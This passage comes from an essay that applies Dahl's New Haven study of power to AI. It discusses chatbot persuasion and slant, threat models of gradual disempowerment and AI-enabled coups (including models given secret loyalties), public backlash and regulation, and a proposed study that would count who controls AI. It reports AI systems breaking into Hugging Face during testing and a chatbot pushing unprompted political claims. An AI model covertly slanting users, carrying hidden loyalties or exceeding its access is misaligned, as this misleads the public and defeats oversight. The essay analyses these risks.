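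An incident in May 2025 supports them. Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was so obvious that it became news. But the same research project suggests how a company could influence users more effectively. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media, and instructed the assistant to present it favorably to some of them and evenly to others. The favorable version moved opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did later, and 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks afterward. A slant therefore seems to work much better on subjects that users are already discussing. When people ask a chatbot about an upcoming ballot measure, the company doesn't have to introduce the subject itself.

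Even a small effect can decide a close election. If a chatbot swayed one voter in a hundred in a city where 50,000 people vote, it would change 500 votes. Richard Lee lost the 1951 election by two votes. A company with a popular chatbot also has a larger audience than John Day Jackson had with his two newspapers, and a slant is harder to notice because users cannot see what the chatbot tells their neighbors.

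Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in real politics as the experiments suggest, there should be signs of it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. This is a good argument against large effects, but it is less convincing against an effect of one or two points, which would be hard to separate from the other influences on an election.

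If every campaign uses AI, the advantage may go to whoever supplies it. Hackenburg and his coauthors point out that a developer can tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even when both sides have equal access. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but that persuasiveness varied by supplier, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and his coauthors also take seriously the possibility that cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a tenants' group that could never have afforded canvassers, which would make influence more dispersed.

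Administrative labor is the conversion with the least direct evidence, though it may become the most important. Lee's alliance needed planners, lawyers and party workers, and John Golden kept the Democratic organization going partly by handing out jobs. A politician whose staff is mostly software has fewer people to pay, reward or persuade. The experiment with canvassers is a small example, since a model raised more money than the people it replaced, who earned £140 an hour. Raising money for a well-known charity is much simpler than running a redevelopment agency, but it is the sort of work that party organizations once needed hundreds of people to do.

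### Whether votes and cooperation would still count

Dahl's forecast that a large group of citizens would beat the notables in an open conflict depends on votes affecting the outcome. Two works from 2025 give reasons to think that a group's size could come to matter less.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments tax wages and depend on soldiers and clerks, and companies depend on workers, who can strike or leave. If AI does the work more cheaply, each organization has a reason to use fewer people, and any that refuses may lose to competitors that switch to AI. Governments could then raise most of their revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to care what everyone else thinks, even if nobody planned or wanted this.

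*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about people who deliberately try to seize power. Such people have always needed many others to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. A soldier may not fire on a crowd, and an official may leak the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove this protection if a leader replaced these people with systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside a company might also give a model a secret loyalty that persists when others adopt it, or a small group might keep the most useful AI abilities for itself.

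New Haven's history shows a gap in the first argument. The Economic Notables lost to Lee because more people voted for him than for his opponent, not because they needed the city's workers, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Most pensioners, for example, do no paid work, but politicians still court them. Kulveit and his coauthors could reply that pensioners won their benefits while they or their children were still needed, and that a society where hardly anyone is needed might treat them differently. There is no good historical case of such a society with free elections, so the example of pensioners weakens their argument without refuting it.

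Forethought's argument applies more directly to the vote, because elections depend on clerks to count the ballots honestly and on the police and the army to obey the winner. If a few people's AI systems did all of that work, the voters' numbers would give them only as much influence as those people allowed. Handing over the work would take a long series of decisions, however, and most of them would be visible. A legislature would have to pay for the systems, and rival parties and companies would have strong reasons to inspect them. The danger is greater where an army or a security service can buy AI in secret.

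*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was not written as a reply to either work, but it disputes an assumption they share. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technology changes society only as fast as organizations can adopt it, which usually takes decades. They expect people to spend more of their time supervising AI and to remain in charge of it. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would create the concentration of power that such restrictions are supposed to prevent. Their main claim is about adoption, so Anthropic's revenue is more relevant to it than how well models perform on tests. That revenue more than tripled in three months, largely because of demand for coding and similar work. This suggests that some organizations adopt AI much faster than the historical pattern would predict, although writing software is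 very different from running a police department.

AI could also weaken ordinary people's position without replacing anybody, by making their slack less useful. Take the earlier example of ten bankers with 20 units each and a hundred citizens with one unit each. When everyone uses 5 per cent, the bankers lead by 10 units to 5, but angry citizens who raise their share to 15 per cent win by 15 to 10. Now suppose the bankers have AI that attends every hearing and answers every objection, so that they use half their resources without giving up an evening. They bring 100 units, and the citizens can match that only by using everything they have. If the citizens have the same tools and also use half, they lose by 100 to 50. The ratio is the same as when everyone used 5 per cent, but the citizens can now only double their effort, when before they could have multiplied it by twenty.

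These changes would not necessarily make inequality cumulative. If votes remain equal but officials stop caring about them, people still hold the same resources, and the inequalities in what they hold are as dispersed as before. But one resource has come to dominate the rest, which violates a different item on Dahl's list of six, and most of the other resources no longer have much effect.

### What could disperse influence again

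Voting still dispersed some influence in 2026. On the same day that most of the AI networks' Republicans lost close races, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping to decide important races. The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' power than the congressional results because they concerned one subject and did not depend on how people felt about a party. They resemble the disputes over shopping malls in Lawrence, Kansas, where determined voters beat developers. But a company that loses one site can often build elsewhere, so local victories may move data centers without reducing anyone's computing power.

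Public opinion also favours restraint. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Few issues in New Haven had such one-sided public opinion, and a politician who wants to take on AI companies can count on a large audience. But people who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want any particular law, and they may vote on prices or immigration instead.

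Some of this opinion has become law. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores helped write, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue over $500 million will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in under twenty minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that size. The reports matter more, because they give officials and rivals information that only the developer would otherwise have. The law also remains in place despite Bores's defeat, which limits what Leading the Future gained by opposing him.

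In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state may lose, but the suit shows that elected officials will openly oppose one of the country's most powerful AI companies. New Haven's mayors, who relied on businessmen's confidence, rarely did anything comparable.

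The law and the lawsuit restrict how companies behave but leave the same people in control of AI. This is roughly Dahl's preferred remedy of limiting what an economic advantage can do in politics. Both are vulnerable to a single federal decision. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and if Congress adopted a weak one, the industry could escape the rules of New York, California and every other state at once.

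The premise would be easier to defend if it were that influence concentrates faster than elections and laws can disperse it. The patricians are a discouraging precedent because they kept the mayor's office for sixteen years after the secret ballot arrived, and in Epoch AI's simple example computing power becomes concentrated in far less time. But voters and legislators in 2026 were reacting to AI within a few years of its becoming popular, when its owners had nothing like the patricians' hold on public office.

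### People who control AI and the systems themselves

Influence could also pass to AI systems that nobody controls. Kulveit and his coauthors worry most about this outcome. It could happen without any person becoming more powerful, for example if every company followed its AI's advice because companies that ignored it went bankrupt. Executives would still be rich and sign off on decisions, but they could not reject the AI's advice without risking bankruptcy.

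Dahl's categories fit the people who control AI much better than they fit AI systems themselves. An AI developer's chief executive can have wealth, friends in government, a public reputation and a vote, so a researcher can check whether people who lead in AI also lead in these other resources. An AI system has no legal vote or office, and it is unclear whether it can have wealth or standing apart from its owner's. It may still affect what officials do. If a mayor adopts a plan that an AI system wrote, the mayor would count as the leader under Dahl's test. The same would be true if a human assistant had written the plan, but a researcher could then add the assistant to the list of leaders.

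The two outcomes also call for different remedies. Having many developers and open models helps prevent a few people from gaining too much, because no single group can then do what others cannot. But it may do nothing about systems that nobody controls, and more developers could make that problem worse by increasing the pressure to hand over decisions. People who confuse the two outcomes can also easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The defeat of Leading the Future's candidates, for instance, is evidence about the power of rich people, not about how far their companies depend on AI.

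### A New Haven count for today

Researchers could test the argument about people with a modern version of Dahl's count. They would first write rules for who controls AI, as Dahl did for Economic Notables. Someone might qualify by meeting any of these conditions:

1. Chief executive or director of a company with one of the ten most capable models.
2. Holder of at least 5 per cent of the votes in such a company.
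3. Executive who decides how to allocate at least 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power.
4. Person who can change the instructions of a model with more than 50 million users.
5. Public official with authority over a government's own use of the strongest models.

The thresholds are arbitrary, so the researchers should publish them before looking at any decisions and also report results for a longer and a shorter list. They should not limit the list to people who live in the place under study, because that can leave out people who matter, such as New Haven's suburban businessmen and the distant executives of Yankee City's shoe factories.

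The other list would contain people who initiated or blocked important decisions in several issue-areas. These should include some areas that matter directly to AI companies, such as AI regulation and electricity for data centers, and some that matter to them much less, such as schools and policing. Cumulative influence would show up as success in the second group, where these people have no special business interest. For each decision, the researchers would record what every side wanted, as Schumaker did in Lawrence, and ask officials which proposals they had dropped and why.

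Comparing the two lists gives the three overlap measures from Dahl's count. The researchers would also check each person who controls AI against separate lists of the very rich, senior officeholders, owners of large news or social media companies, and people with a large popular following. The same few people could gradually appear on more of these lists even while influence over decisions stayed the same for some time.

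The next table uses invented figures for a country with 5 million adults, of whom 200 control AI. Each of five issue-areas has 20 leading places. In the first year, a different person fills each of the 100 places. The other two columns show two possible outcomes after five years.

| | First year | Fifth year: success in many fields | Fifth year: success in their own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 5 | 6 | 16 |
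| Electricity and data centers | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Party nominations | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Schools | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Policing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Places held by people who control AI | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Number of such people | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Number of leaders | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of leaders who control AI | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Share of people who control AI who are leaders | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Overrepresentation | 2,000 times | About 2,800 times | 5,000 times |

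People who control AI hold 20 places in both versions of the fifth year. In one version, 20 people hold one place each in their own field, and in the other, ten people hold two each. The standard measures make the version with 20 people look almost twice as serious because it involves twice as many people. The version with ten is more worrying for Dahl's question, because they have moved into nominations, schools and policing, and each leads in two fields, which only three public officials did in Dahl's New Haven. In the version with 20, an industry has gained great power over its own regulation, which is a serious but more familiar problem. The number of fields involved and the number of people who lead in more than one therefore matter at least as much as the overall overlap.

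Repeating the count every year would show a trend, which Dahl's single count for the 1950s could not, but small changes would mean little. If people who control AI had a steady 8 per cent chance of filling each of the 100 places, their total would typically vary by about three from year to year through luck alone. A rise from eight to eleven could therefore easily be due to chance, but five rises in a row, or a first appearance in three fields at once, would be much harder to explain that way.

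The count would have the same weaknesses as Dahl's. For example, it would miss donors' indirect influence and proposals that officials never make. A developer could also hide a very capable model, so the researchers might leave out the people who control it.

A newer problem is that many leaders could rely on the same AI for advice. Suppose 60 of the 100 leaders in the first year use one company's AI to summarize evidence and draft proposals. They come from different parties, disagree in public and have never met anyone at the company. The count would still include only eight people who control AI, so influence would look dispersed. But if the system consistently leaves out one option, those 60 leaders may never consider it. Judging by the social media experiment, a slant would also work best here, because the leaders raise the subjects themselves.

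Researchers could look for this by recording which AI systems officials use and comparing the officials' drafts with what the systems produce. A better test would use model updates. When a company replaces the model behind its assistant, all the officials who use that assistant get new advice at about the same time, while officials who use a competitor's do not. If the first group's proposals then shift in the same direction and the second group's do not, the advice is probably affecting policy. An update might change the style of a draft without changing its substance, so researchers would need to classify proposals by what they would do. They would also need access to officials' records, which governments may be reluctant to give.
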